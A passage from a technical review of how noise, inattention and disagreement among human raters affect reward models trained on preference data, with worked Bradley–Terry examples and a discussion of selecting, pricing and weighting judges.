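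Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, found a similar benefit from wide gaps in human data. They trained a first reward model on a public dataset of human comparisons and used its scores to estimate the gap in each pair. They then trained new reward models on only the pairs with the largest estimated gaps and used these to train language models. GPT-4 compared the resulting answers with the human-preferred answers in the dataset:

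| Language model | Win rate with all pairs | Win rate with the widest pairs | Share of pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 75.0% | 50% |

Random subsets did not produce gains this large, so the improvement didn't come just from using less data. But the table shows the best share for each model, chosen after seeing the results, which probably exaggerates the benefit. Performance also fell when Lin and colleagues removed too many pairs. They suggest that the remaining data taught the reward model an oversimplified idea of what people prefer.

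Their theoretical explanation is weaker than their experiment. They measure the error from using one label in place of the true choice probability and conclude that it falls as the gap widens. But their calculation treats the choice probability and the gap as unrelated, even though the Bradley–Terry formula makes one depend on the other. With that dependence included, the error is largest at a gap of about 1.3 and falls to zero at an exact tie. A label can also have a small error of this kind and still be uninformative, as happens when a perfect judge labels pairs with very wide gaps.

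A simpler explanation is that many labels on the close pairs were unreliable. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 83% of pairs in the fifth with the widest estimated gaps, but on fewer than half in the fifth with the narrowest. Random errors alone would lower agreement only to about half, so some of these labels may reflect a different standard from GPT-4's. Removing the labels on close pairs can help even if a careful judge's labels on those pairs would be useful.

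### More accurate reward models can train worse language models

In Lin and colleagues' experiment, reward models trained on the full dataset and on the filtered one were about equally accurate on held-out pairs, but the win rates of the language models trained with them differed by up to 10.7 percentage points. The filtered data made the reward models more confident, meaning that they scored the two responses in a test pair further apart, and this may have made them more effective for training language models.

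Razin and colleagues' earlier result on reward variance would explain such a difference. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports a related finding from question-answering experiments, where language models trained with moderately accurate reward models did better than those trained with highly accurate ones.

These findings differ from the case for noisy judges because they concern a later stage of training. They compare how well reward models of different accuracy train a policy, not how well different people's judgments train a reward model. A less accurate reward model might have learned from noisy judges, but it might also be smaller or have stopped training early.

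The two effects can work against each other. Most pipelines assume β = 1 for every judge, so the reward gaps learned from a judge whose true β is 5 are five times as wide as those learned from a judge at β = 1, and the reward variance is 25 times as large. Unless the developer rescales the scores, Razin and colleagues' lower bound on training time is lower by a factor of about 2.9 for the judge at β = 5.

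## How the errors of real raters behave

The case for noisier judges assumes that people make fewer mistakes as the reward gap between two answers grows. Simulated judges behave this way because researchers program them to. This is harder to establish for people, because nobody knows the true gap. Researchers can instead measure how often judges agree with one another, how often they agree with their own earlier judgments, and whether agreement rises with the strength of preference that judges report.

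### What agreement rates can show

Freedman and colleagues report that annotators and researchers judging language model outputs disagreed 23% to 37% of the time in three early papers on learning from human feedback (Stiennon et al., 2020; Bai et al., 2022; Ouyang et al., 2022). If all pairs were equally hard and judges erred independently, each judge would pick the worse answer about 13% to 25% of the time. The most informative judge for a single pair errs 8% of the time, and two such judges would disagree on only 15% of pairs. By this rough calculation, typical annotators are already noisier than the ideal, so a developer would gain little by looking for noisier ones.

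Newer figures are similar. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, collected four human judgments per pair. Agreement averaged 67%, ranging from 60% to 74% across 11 kinds of task. *Aya Model* (2024) also reports an average of 67%, from repeated judgments in five languages. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% on a sample of 300 prompts. The language models that *TaP* used as annotators agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, which could mean that they were more accurate or that they shared biases.

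How often raters agree depends heavily on the task. In *SocialArena* (2026), which tests the social intelligence of language models, three annotators chose among four options and all agreed on 39% of items. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators also chose among four options, but they were comparing chains of reasoning, and all agreed on 70 of 100 items. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each turn of a conversation and all agreed about 25% of the time.

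None of these figures shows whether the errors are graded. Two judges who disagree on 30% of pairs might each reverse 18% of their answers at random, however wide the gap. Or they might be perfect on the 40% of pairs with wide gaps and choose at random on the rest, which is an extreme form of graded noise. Adding a third judge doesn't help, because three judges would be unanimous on 55% of pairs in both cases. Five judges would be unanimous on 36% of pairs with random flips and 44% with graded noise. Telling the two apart this way therefore takes at least four votes per pair, more than most preference datasets contain.

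### Do errors become rarer as preferences get stronger?

The clearest evidence of graded errors comes from the tilted-bar task described earlier, in which the true gaps ranged up to 3. Xing found that the pooled choices follow a logistic curve with β = 1.14, so people were right about 76% of the time at a gap of 1 and 97% at a gap of 3. Individual values of β ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, so the formula predicts that at a gap of 1 the least consistent person would be right 61% of the time and the most consistent 94%.

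Evidence about language model outputs is weaker but supports the same conclusion. *HREF* accepted only annotators who correctly judged at least nine out of ten pairs with an easily visible difference. These annotators agreed with one another only 67% of the time on ordinary pairs. They probably made more errors when the two outputs were closer in quality, though differences of taste could also have lowered agreement.

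A better test asks the same person twice, which removes differences of taste between people. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this in a study of whether people like answers that draw on stored information about them. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices:

| First judgment | Same answer preferred three days later |
|---|---|
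| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) |

A judge whose only errors were random flips would repeat slight and strong preferences equally often. If each answer was an independent Bradley–Terry choice with no ties, the repeat rates imply that βΔ was about 0.9 for slight preferences and 1.7 for strong ones, so the gaps would be about twice as wide for strong preferences. But a difference in repeat rates this large would arise by chance about one time in six, even if the 75 judgments were independent. They may not be, because they came from only ten people.

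Raters also changed their judgments often. People who called one answer "much better" failed to choose it again about a quarter of the time. Because slight preferences were inconsistent, the researchers tested their reward model only on strong ones, which removed the close pairs where graded noise would be most visible.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) uses a much larger dataset, HelpSteer3, in which several people rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 3. The researchers set aside one person's vote and checked whether it matched the direction of the others' votes, using only pairs on which the others were unanimous. Across 7,165 votes, it matched 96.4% of the time when the preference was weak and 100% when it was moderate or strong.

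The rise in agreement is statistically clear, but a perfect record over nearly 4,000 human votes is suspicious. The earlier HelpSteer2 data excluded pairs on which ratings differed widely. If HelpSteer3 was filtered similarly, few pairs with a strong preference and one opposing vote would remain. Khorasani and colleagues add that their result can't distinguish a wider reward gap from one that is wider only relative to the judges' noise.

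Other results fit the formula less well. In *Aya Model*, agreement between humans depended less on how close a contest was than agreement between humans and GPT-4 did. Two people agreed 67% of the time in a contest where one model's win rate was 71% to 83%, and 71% of the time in a contest where its win rate was 44% to 53%. This is only weak evidence against graded errors, because two models can be evenly matched overall but give answers of very different quality to each prompt.

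In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), pairs of Korean annotators scored answers from 1 to 5 and gave the same score 52% of the time. They agreed most on the worst answers and least on the best. With a single β, the error rate depends only on the gap between two answers, so a gap of 1 should be as easy to judge between two poor answers as between two excellent ones. If people find excellent answers harder to tell apart, a learner will underestimate the gaps between them, and this problem will grow as models improve.

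### Close answers and hidden differences

Xing's *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* raises a more fundamental objection. A pair of answers can be hard to judge because they are close in value, or because the difference between them is large but hard to notice. For example, one answer may be fluent and well organized but contain a subtle error with serious consequences. Judges who miss the error will split almost evenly, and a Bradley–Terry learner will assign the two answers nearly equal values.

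Xing writes the log odds that a judge prefers A to B as

ℓ = η + βΔ

Here Δ is the difference in value that the judge would see after considering all the relevant information. The attention multiplier β measures how much of that difference influences the choice. The default η covers everything else that favors one answer, such as its position on the screen or its format. Unlike the earlier β, which was fixed for each judge, this β can vary between pairs.

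The model is motivated by rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the effort of gathering information. If each unit of information takes effort κ to gather, the best strategy gives β = 1/κ. So β is high for finding an obvious spelling mistake, which takes little effort, and low for checking a drug dose against a medical reference, which takes much more.

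For example, suppose one pair has a gap of 0.2 and β = 1, while another has a gap of 10 and β = 0.02. With no default, βΔ is 0.2 for both pairs, and judges prefer the better answer 55% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 estimates a gap of 0.2 for both, which is right for the first pair but 50 times too small for the second. The case for noisy judges relies on a high error rate being evidence of a small gap, so it fails when a large difference is hard for judges to see.

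In the extreme case where β is zero, the gap has no effect on the votes, so an even split carries no information. An even split can also occur when a default cancels a real difference, as when Δ = 1 and β = 1 but the worse answer's format gives it an advantage of 1.

### Why choices can't separate attention from value

More votes on the same pair determine ℓ more precisely, but they don't solve the problem, because choices reveal only the product βΔ and the default η adds a third unknown.

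Comparing more pairs doesn't help either if β can vary freely from pair to pair. Without defaults, any scores that put the majority's choice ahead in every pair can reproduce the votes exactly, with β for each pair set to ℓ divided by the difference in scores. The votes then determine only the order of the answers, which a perfect judge's votes would also determine, so noise has no advantage. If defaults can vary freely too, any scores will fit the votes, including scores in the reverse order.

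The learner therefore needs some restriction on β or some information from outside the votes. If β is the same for every pair a person judges, the learner can still infer the relative sizes of the gaps from that person's error rates. A learner might also estimate how β depends on the subject or the judge's expertise. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how well a judge's answers are likely to match the judge's true preferences. In a setting where annotators were likely to be unreliable, preference models trained this way gave more weight to factual accuracy.

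Khorasani and colleagues prove that a learner who knows the margins can sometimes separate the size of a gap from the noise on a prompt. Suppose the learner knows the score (gap − margin)/noise for each comparison, and the margin is 1 for A over B, for B over C, and for A over C. Adding the first two scores and subtracting the third cancels the unknown gaps and leaves −1/noise. If the margin for A over C is 2 instead, the margins cancel too, and the result is zero whatever the noise. Real strength labels don't supply these scores, and most prompts in the paper's data have only one pair of answers.

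### Every majority right, but the ranking wrong

Uneven attention can also damage the learned order. Xing gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, worth 2, 1 and 0. There are no defaults, but judges pay much more attention to the difference between B and C than to the other differences. Choosing one value for the overall level of attention gives these votes:

| Comparison | True gap | β | Votes for the better answer |
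|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% |

The majority picks the better answer in every pair. But if each pair is equally common in the data, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 1.0 for A, 1.1 for B and 0 for C. The learner ranks B above A, although A is better and the majority prefers it to B.

This happens because, when all pairs are equally common, Bradley–Terry ranks answers by their average share of votes. A wins 60% against both rivals. B wins only 40% against A but 88% against C, for an average of 64%, so it ranks first. Judges noticed B's advantage over C but missed most of A's larger advantage over C. A perfect judge's votes would have produced the correct ranking, so in this case noise makes even the order wrong.

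*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) offers a partial answer. It proves that reward learning respects pairwise majorities under assumptions it describes as mild and often satisfied in practice, and that a small change to the training objective guarantees this more generally. Xing's example lies outside those assumptions. The changed objective would rank A first in that example, but it wouldn't recover the sizes of the gaps.

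### Looking for uneven attention in Chatbot Arena

Uneven attention can show up in the votes. If every answer has a single score, the log odds around any loop of comparisons must add up to zero. In the example, A beats B with log odds of 0.4 and B beats C with log odds of 2, so A should beat C with log odds of 2.4, or 92% of the time. A wins only 60% of the time, so no set of scores can fit all three results.

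Xing looked for such inconsistencies in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. The dataset had 57,477 contests among 64 models. After excluding ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. Xing then divided the variation in log odds into a part that a single score per model can explain and a cyclic part that it can't.

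The cyclic part was 4.2% of the total. Sampling error alone would produce some inconsistency, so Xing simulated votes from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model 2,000 times. The simulated cyclic share averaged 2.5% and rarely reached 4.2% (p = 0.008). The excess remained when Xing required 50 or 200 votes per pair instead of 100, but the evidence for it weakened when ties counted as half a win for each model (p = 0.06).

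This is good evidence that a single score per model doesn't fit the votes exactly, but the misfit is small. The single scores explain nearly 96% of the variation, and after correcting for sampling error they lose about 0.0013 bits of information per vote.

The result also doesn't show that uneven attention is the cause. Each contest between two models pools votes from many people on many prompts, and pooling across either people or prompts can create cycles. The platform also chose which models to compare. The excess was largest on coding prompts (8.1%, against 4.5% expected), which Xing considers the hardest to judge, but there was too little data to rule out chance. There was no excess on mathematical prompts, which are presumably also hard to judge.

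### Response times and gaze

Since votes can't separate attention from value, Xing recommends recording how people reach their decisions. The visual task recorded response times. People took an average of 2.2 seconds when the two bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference in closeness was largest. One response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of that difference, whereas the choice carried almost none.

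People also tended to choose the bar they looked at longer. At the same true gap, looking at one bar for a second longer than the other raised the log odds of choosing it by 0.91, almost as much as improving it by a full level. This resembles the default η, which favors an option regardless of its value. But people may also look longer at an option because they are already inclined to choose it.

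The experiment doesn't test whether response times can distinguish a hidden difference from a small one, because nothing in the task was hidden. In the drift-diffusion model, a judge gathers evidence at a speed equal to the gap. If a hidden difference supplies evidence slowly, the judge will be slow and inaccurate, just as with a close pair. A judge who overlooks the difference completely might instead answer quickly, which would be misleading because a fast answer would look like a sign of a wide gap. Response times also gave no useful gain in Kaufmann and colleagues' experiment, which is another reason for caution.

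### Judgments that change with wording and occasion

In Xing's model, judges would agree on a stable value if they considered everything. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether such a value always exists. They draw on decades of survey research, including Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway.

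Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same behavior in two datasets of ratings on a scale of about 100 points. In PRISM, people rated responses from language models, and in PluriHarms they rated how harmful prompts were. When one person had rated two very similar items, the researchers counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent. The ratings were inconsistent in 20% of these cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

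In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt and response were identical. The researchers judged that 25 of these involved content nobody would have a real preference about. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another 14, the researchers thought the person had formed an opinion on the spot from whatever seemed important at the time.

The "Hello" case shows that ratings can be very unreliable, but it isn't evidence against graded noise in comparisons, because the Bradley–Terry formula also predicts a random choice between two equally good greetings. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a person who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable.

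Sensitivity to wording is harder to reconcile with the formula. PluriHarms contains pairs of prompts that ask for essentially the same thing in different words. On these, 17% of one person's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave the maximum harm rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a more technical version of the same request. If wording affects ratings consistently, collecting more votes will only measure that effect more precisely.

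The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators also gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency isn't symmetric noise around a common value. The rating scale may explain part of the pattern, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

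They consider the objection that a richer noise model, with separate parameters for each annotator and item, could absorb these effects. They reply that the causes need different treatment. A developer should discard answers from people with no opinion but rewrite the question if people misunderstood it. Inattention doesn't explain all the inconsistencies, because some remained among annotators who passed attention checks. It is still unknown whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

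These results concern ratings of single items, and comparisons may be more stable. A rater whose standards become stricter during the day will rate everything lower but might still prefer the same answer in each pair.

### Judges who contradict the reference reward

In the Bradley–Terry model, even the noisiest judge picks the better option at least half the time. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports human labels that fall below this limit. People compared clips of a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen, and their choices contradicted the task's official reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in the other.

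Graded noise can't produce the 60% error rate in these labels, which Yang and colleagues call exceptionally noisy, and random flips could do so only if judges reversed most of their answers. The judges may instead have used a different standard from the official reward. For example, they might have preferred clips in which the hand was making progress to clips in which it had collected more reward so far. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that people's preferences also depend on what they believe the agent can do. Two judges may prefer different clips if one expects the hand to recover from an awkward grip and the other expects it to drop the pen.

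Yang and colleagues' method scored 89 when 55% of the labels in its dataset contradicted the official reward, and 70 when 60% did, even though that reward determined the scores. If the training results depended on the labels, the labels can't have been useless. However, the method also learned from recorded behavior on the task, which may explain much of its success.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) warn in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that a model that describes people's preferences poorly can lead to a poor estimate of the reward. When people don't follow the model the learner assumes, researchers can change the model or try to change how people answer. They ran human studies to find out whether changing how people answer is possible.

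### When the judge's state changes

A judge's standards may also shift with working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who work for long periods under stress, or who see a lot of distressing material, may come to prefer different answers. In the paper's model, the reward depends on the judge's state s as well as the answer, so the probability of preferring A to B is σ(r(A, s) − r(B, s)). The preference data reveal only the average of this probability over the states in which people worked.

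Suppose two answers are equally good, but one is more reassuring, and judges under strain add 2 to its reward for that. If half of all judgments come from people under strain, the reassuring answer gets 88% of their votes and 50% of the rest, or 69% overall. A learner that assumes β = 1 would estimate that the reassuring answer is better by 0.8. If changes in judges' state favored each answer equally often, they would mostly act as extra noise. But if they consistently favor one answer, collecting more votes won't remove the error.

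Shared working conditions can also make judges' errors correlated, which reduces the value of additional judges. If the errors of 1,000 judges have a pairwise correlation of 0.05, their average is about as precise as the average of 20 independent judges.

This is a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, not a measured effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, with less about people who compare answers. Preference datasets rarely record how long someone had been working or what they had seen before, so researchers can't easily test the idea with existing data.

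### What a 70–30 split measures

Differences between people also make it hard to infer the strength of preferences from votes, as the earlier example of 73 people against 27 showed. When perfectly consistent people split 70–30, the split reflects only how many people prefer each option, so the learner estimates the same gap however much each person cares. If the developer hired equal numbers from each side, the estimated gap would fall to zero, although nobody's preferences had changed.

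Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, describe work by Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) on "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a judge's choice but the learner doesn't see, such as the judge's tastes. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that a single reward model fitted to such data ranks answers by their Borda count, which is equivalent to their average share of votes against the alternatives. This ranking can differ greatly from one by average utility.

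Differences in taste can also produce the same votes as uneven attention. Imagine 100 perfectly consistent people, of whom 48 rank the answers A, B, C, 12 rank them A, C, B, and 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats B by 60 to 40, A beats C by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 88 to 12. To the nearest percent, these are the same results as in Xing's example. But if each person values their first choice at 2, their second at 1 and their last at 0, the average value is 1.20 for A and 1.28 for B. B is therefore the best answer on average, whereas in Xing's example it was A. Since the votes are the same in both cases, no one can tell from them alone which answer to prefer.

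Sometimes pooling hides preferences completely. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so the reward model learns no preference even though every rater has a firm one. Dong and colleagues show that a more detailed representation of the answers can expose more of these cycles. In their experiments, reward models with an intermediate level of detail often fitted pooled preferences best.

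A single score also hides whether people agreed. Ghafouri and colleagues criticize current practice for this, citing Siththaranjan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues (2025). Freedman and colleagues cite a proof by Shirali and colleagues (2025) that no single Boltzmann judge can represent a mixture of different ones. Estimating one β for a whole workforce therefore can't solve the problem.

However, graded noise can help when people's tastes differ, if each person's errors follow the formula. Suppose 70% of people prefer A by 0.5 and 30% prefer B by 2, so average utility favors B by 0.25. The next table shows the result when each vote comes from a different person and everyone has the same known β.

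| Each person's β | Votes for A | Estimated gap | Votes needed to distinguish this from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 70% | Not determined | 24 |
| 5 | 65% | 0.12 in favor of A | 45 |
| 1 | 47% | 0.11 in favor of B | 1,200 |
| 0.2 | 49% | 0.24 in favor of B | 6,500 |

When βΔ is small, a person's chance of choosing A is close to ½ + βΔ/4. Averaging these chances over people therefore averages their utilities, so people with stronger preferences have more influence on the total. As β grows, each vote depends less on the strength of the preference, and the total becomes a count of how many people prefer A.

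*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, describes a corresponding result from Gölz and colleagues. When tastes differ, the factor by which a trained policy falls short of the best available average utility can grow exponentially with β. Oko and colleagues study a version of training that limits the size of rewards and reach a more favorable conclusion, calling RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner".

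The benefit of noise in the table depends on everyone having the same β. If the 30 people who prefer B are experts with β = 5 and the other 70 have β = 1, A gets 44% of the votes. If the experts are instead the 70 who prefer A, A gets 68%. The utilities are the same in both cases, but the votes also reflect which group is more consistent.

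## Hiring, assigning and weighting judges

Votes depend on both what judges prefer and how consistent they are, so a developer shapes a reward model by choosing whom to hire and which pairs each judge sees. The cheapest useful judge for one pair can be a poor choice for another.

### How developers choose judges now

Many crowdsourcing platforms test workers on gold questions, whose answers the developer already knows. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* calls this the default approach but notes that gold questions cost money and that many projects have none. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) also lists self-consistency checks, which require a person to answer the same question more than once. Developers can also compare applicants' answers with those of researchers or other raters, as Ouyang and colleagues did in 2022 when they hired labelers for OpenAI's InstructGPT.

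AI companies now also pay for professional expertise. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report, lists advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and $120 for software engineers. Experts make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor, a startup that sells training data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $130 each. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and people with new advanced degrees. Comparing answers is only one of the many kinds of training work these contractors do.

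Language models do some of the judging too. In one method, Constitutional AI, a model picks the better of two answers according to a written list of principles. Liu and colleagues report evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback on summarization and dialogue at much lower cost. They add that bias or overconfidence in the AI judge can distort training, which is why many developers keep some human supervision.

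### What screening selects for

The difficulty of the gold questions determines which judges pass. Suppose applicants must get at least nine out of ten comparisons right:

| Applicant | Passes if every gap is 3 | Passes if every gap is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 1% | 1% |
| β = 0.5 | 43% | 3% |
| β = 1 | 92% | 6% |
| β = 5 | almost 100% | 83% |

Easy screening questions remove people who click at random but keep most judges with graded noise, while hard ones keep only sharp judges. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* uses a dataset in which workers chose the older of two faces. These workers were screened with easy questions, in which the faces differed greatly in age. Such questions are sensible for a developer who wants to remove random clicking without losing information about magnitude.

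Screening by agreement can also favor raters who share a common bias. Suppose most raters like padding, and on 30% of the test pairs this leads the majority to prefer the worse answer. A typical rater with β = 1 sees a gap of 1 in favor of the majority's choice on every pair and agrees with it 73% of the time. A second rater, with β = 5, ignores padding and agrees with the majority on 99% of the other pairs but on fewer than 1% of those where padding misleads the majority, or 70% overall. A cutoff of 72% would reject this second rater, who is the better judge. Using researchers' answers as the standard helps only if the researchers don't share the bias.

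Raw agreement also depends on which pairs a person labeled. A judge with β = 5 picks the better answer only 62% of the time at a gap of 0.1, while a judge with β = 1 does so 95% of the time at a gap of 3. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) addresses part of this problem by estimating the true preferences and each annotator's error rates together, so that people who labeled many ambiguous pairs aren't rated as less reliable for it. But it uses the same error rates for narrow and large wins. It also drops predicted ties from training because its training method requires a winner, although a sharp judge is most informative on near-ties.

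### When an expert is worth the fee

Suppose a judge with β = 1 charges $1 a label and an expert with β = 5 charges $10. The expert's fee is what a software engineer on $120 an hour would cost if each comparison took five minutes. Dividing the Fisher information in a label by its price gives the information per dollar:

| Gap | β = 1, at $1 | β = 5, at $10 | Highest price at which the expert is better value |
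|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.63 | $25.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.59 | $23.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.18 | $7.50 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.017 | $0.85 |

At these prices, the expert is better value than the cheaper judge only when the gap is below about 0.42. At a gap of 1, the expert would have to charge less than the cheaper judge to be worth hiring.

These figures are for measuring the size of a gap. If the developer only needs to know which answer is better, the expert remains the better value up to a wider gap. At a gap of 0.1, reaching 95% accuracy takes about 1,080 labels from the cheaper judge ($1,080) or 43 from the expert ($430). At a gap of 1, it takes 11 labels from the cheaper judge ($11) or one from the expert ($10). At a gap of 3, one label from either judge is enough, so the cheaper judge costs $9 less.

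At the same prices, the two judges are close in value for the reward function with normally distributed gaps described earlier, with the cheaper judge providing about 0.21 units of information about direction per dollar and the expert about 0.19. Dividing the pairs by difficulty, and labeling each pair once, roughly doubles the value of the budget. If the expert labels only the pairs with gaps below 0.42, about a third of the total, and the cheaper judge labels the rest, together they provide about 0.42 units per dollar.

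The developer doesn't know the gaps in advance, but can estimate them with an early version of the reward model or a few votes from cheap judges, then send the close pairs to the expert. This fails when the cheap judges overlook a serious error, since a fluent but dangerous answer can look like a clear winner. The developer should therefore also send experts a random sample of the apparently easy pairs, and all pairs on subjects where mistakes are hard to see.

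### Giving each judge a separate β

Once several judges have labeled the data, the learner has to combine their answers. With a β for each judge in the Bradley–Terry formula, no separate weights are necessary. The derivative used earlier to calculate Fisher information also gives the size and direction of an answer's pull on the estimated gap. With y = 1 if the judge picks A and y = 0 if the judge picks B, it is

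β(y − σ(βΔ))

The term in parentheses measures how surprising the answer is, and β determines how much the surprise counts. If the current estimate is 1, the four possible answers have these effects:

| Judge | Picks A | Picks B |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | +0.27 | −0.73 |
| β = 5 | +0.03 | −4.97 |

The estimate hardly changes when the sharp judge picks A, because the learner had already given that answer a high probability, but it falls steeply when the sharp judge picks B. The noisier judge's answers change the estimate moderately either way. The best estimate is the gap at which all these changes add up to zero.

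Most reward models use one β for all judges. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the standard Bradley–Terry formula is a special case of a more general model, with the noise scale fixed at 1. If judges differ in β, the gap estimated this way depends on which judges made the comparisons. Suppose the true gap is 1, and judges at β = 1 and β = 5 each compare the same pair 100 times. They pick A about 73 and 99 times, or 86% of the time overall. A learner that assumes β = 1 for both would estimate a gap of 1.8. It would estimate 1 from the noisier judge's choices alone and 5 from the sharper judge's.

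A shared β is a particular problem when a developer follows the advice to divide pairs by difficulty. An expert with β = 5 is right as often at a gap of 0.2 as a judge with β = 1 is at a gap of 1, so the reward model would assign both pairs the same gap. Assigning judges by difficulty without recording who labeled what could therefore make the model's estimates of magnitude worse than random assignment would.

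A common alternative is to give unreliable people's answers less weight. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest multiplying each annotator's part of the training loss by a reliability score, which could combine how consistent the annotator's answers are over time and across changes of wording or order. This makes sense for people who answer carelessly or have no opinion, but it is the wrong correction for graded noise. In the example above, giving the noisier judge a fifth of the sharper judge's weight raises the estimated gap from 1.8 to 2.9, further from the true value of 1. If a pair has only one judge, the weight doesn't change the best estimate, because it multiplies every term in the loss equally.

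Consistency scores also need to account for the gap between the two responses in a pair. A developer who tests consistency on close pairs will penalize good judges for noise that the formula already predicts.

The evidence that separate βs improve real rankings is modest. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, separate βs raised accuracy from 79.0% to 79.2% on the face data and from 68.0% to 69.6% on a smaller dataset about reading difficulty. The face data's creators had already removed workers who failed gold questions, which left less to correct. When the researchers added simulated spammers, up to 44% of the workforce, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model got much worse, while the models with separate βs held up much better. These tests all measured the order of items, so they don't show how much separate βs would improve estimates of magnitude.

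A separate parameter for each judge also has to match the kind of error that judge makes. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) contrasts a model that multiplies the gap by a judge's β with one in which the judge's answers follow the shared formula but are reversed at a fixed rate. Both models can fit a judge who picks the worse answer 38% of the time at a gap of 1, but at a gap of 3 the first predicts errors 18% of the time and the second 26%. About 200 gold questions with a gap of 3 would usually be enough to tell which model fits the judge better.

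### How to estimate β

In Freedman and colleagues' procedure, every judge compares the same pair repeatedly, and the learner takes the log odds of each judge's choices. If three judges pick A 62%, 73% and 92% of the time, the log odds are 0.5, 1 and 2.4. Each figure is the judge's β multiplied by the gap in reward between A and B. The gap is the same for every judge, so the third judge is about five times as sharp as the first, whatever the gap is. If the developer knows the gap, dividing by it gives the βs themselves.

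Freedman and colleagues tested the procedure with two simulated judges at β = 0.01 and β = 1, scaling the estimates so that the larger was always 1. The mean squared error was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. That is accurate enough to tell a judge who chooses almost at random from a much better one, but not to distinguish a β of 0.01 from one of 0.2. Human judges, unlike simulated ones, also remember pairs they have already judged, so a developer would probably need to use different pairs with similar gaps.

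Estimating β from pairs with known gaps takes as many labels as estimating a gap when β is known, because the formula contains only the product of the two. Estimating β to within 10% therefore takes at least 228 labels. The best pairs have a gap of 2.4/β, which is 2.4 for a judge with β = 1 and 0.48 for a judge with β = 5. Gold questions with very wide gaps can't measure a sharp judge's β because the judge will get them all right. Workers made about 61 comparisons each in the face data and 19 in the reading data, so even with ideal pairs and known gaps, the standard error of each worker's β would be about 19% and 35%, respectively.

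A perfect score on a short test makes the estimated β infinite. A prior, an assumption about which values are likely before seeing the data, prevents this. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for recognizing emotions, uses a prior that treats annotators as fairly reliable but not perfect. It estimates reliability as a number between 0 and 1 instead of as β, but a prior works for β too.

The learner can also estimate the βs and the rewards together from ordinary data, without gold questions. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) also takes this approach, and each round of its estimation is guaranteed not to worsen the fit. But choices alone can't separate β from the scale of the rewards, so the learner needs outside information or a convention to fix that scale.

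*Finding the Signal in the Spam* rescales the rewards after each round so that their typical size is 1, and adjusts the βs to compensate. This preserves the relative sizes of gaps within one dataset. But if a developer rescales a dataset of spelling corrections and a dataset of medical corrections separately, the rewards in both will have a typical size of 1, so gaps in one can't be compared with gaps in the other. Including some pairs that link the two datasets, or some judges who work on both, would make the gaps comparable again.

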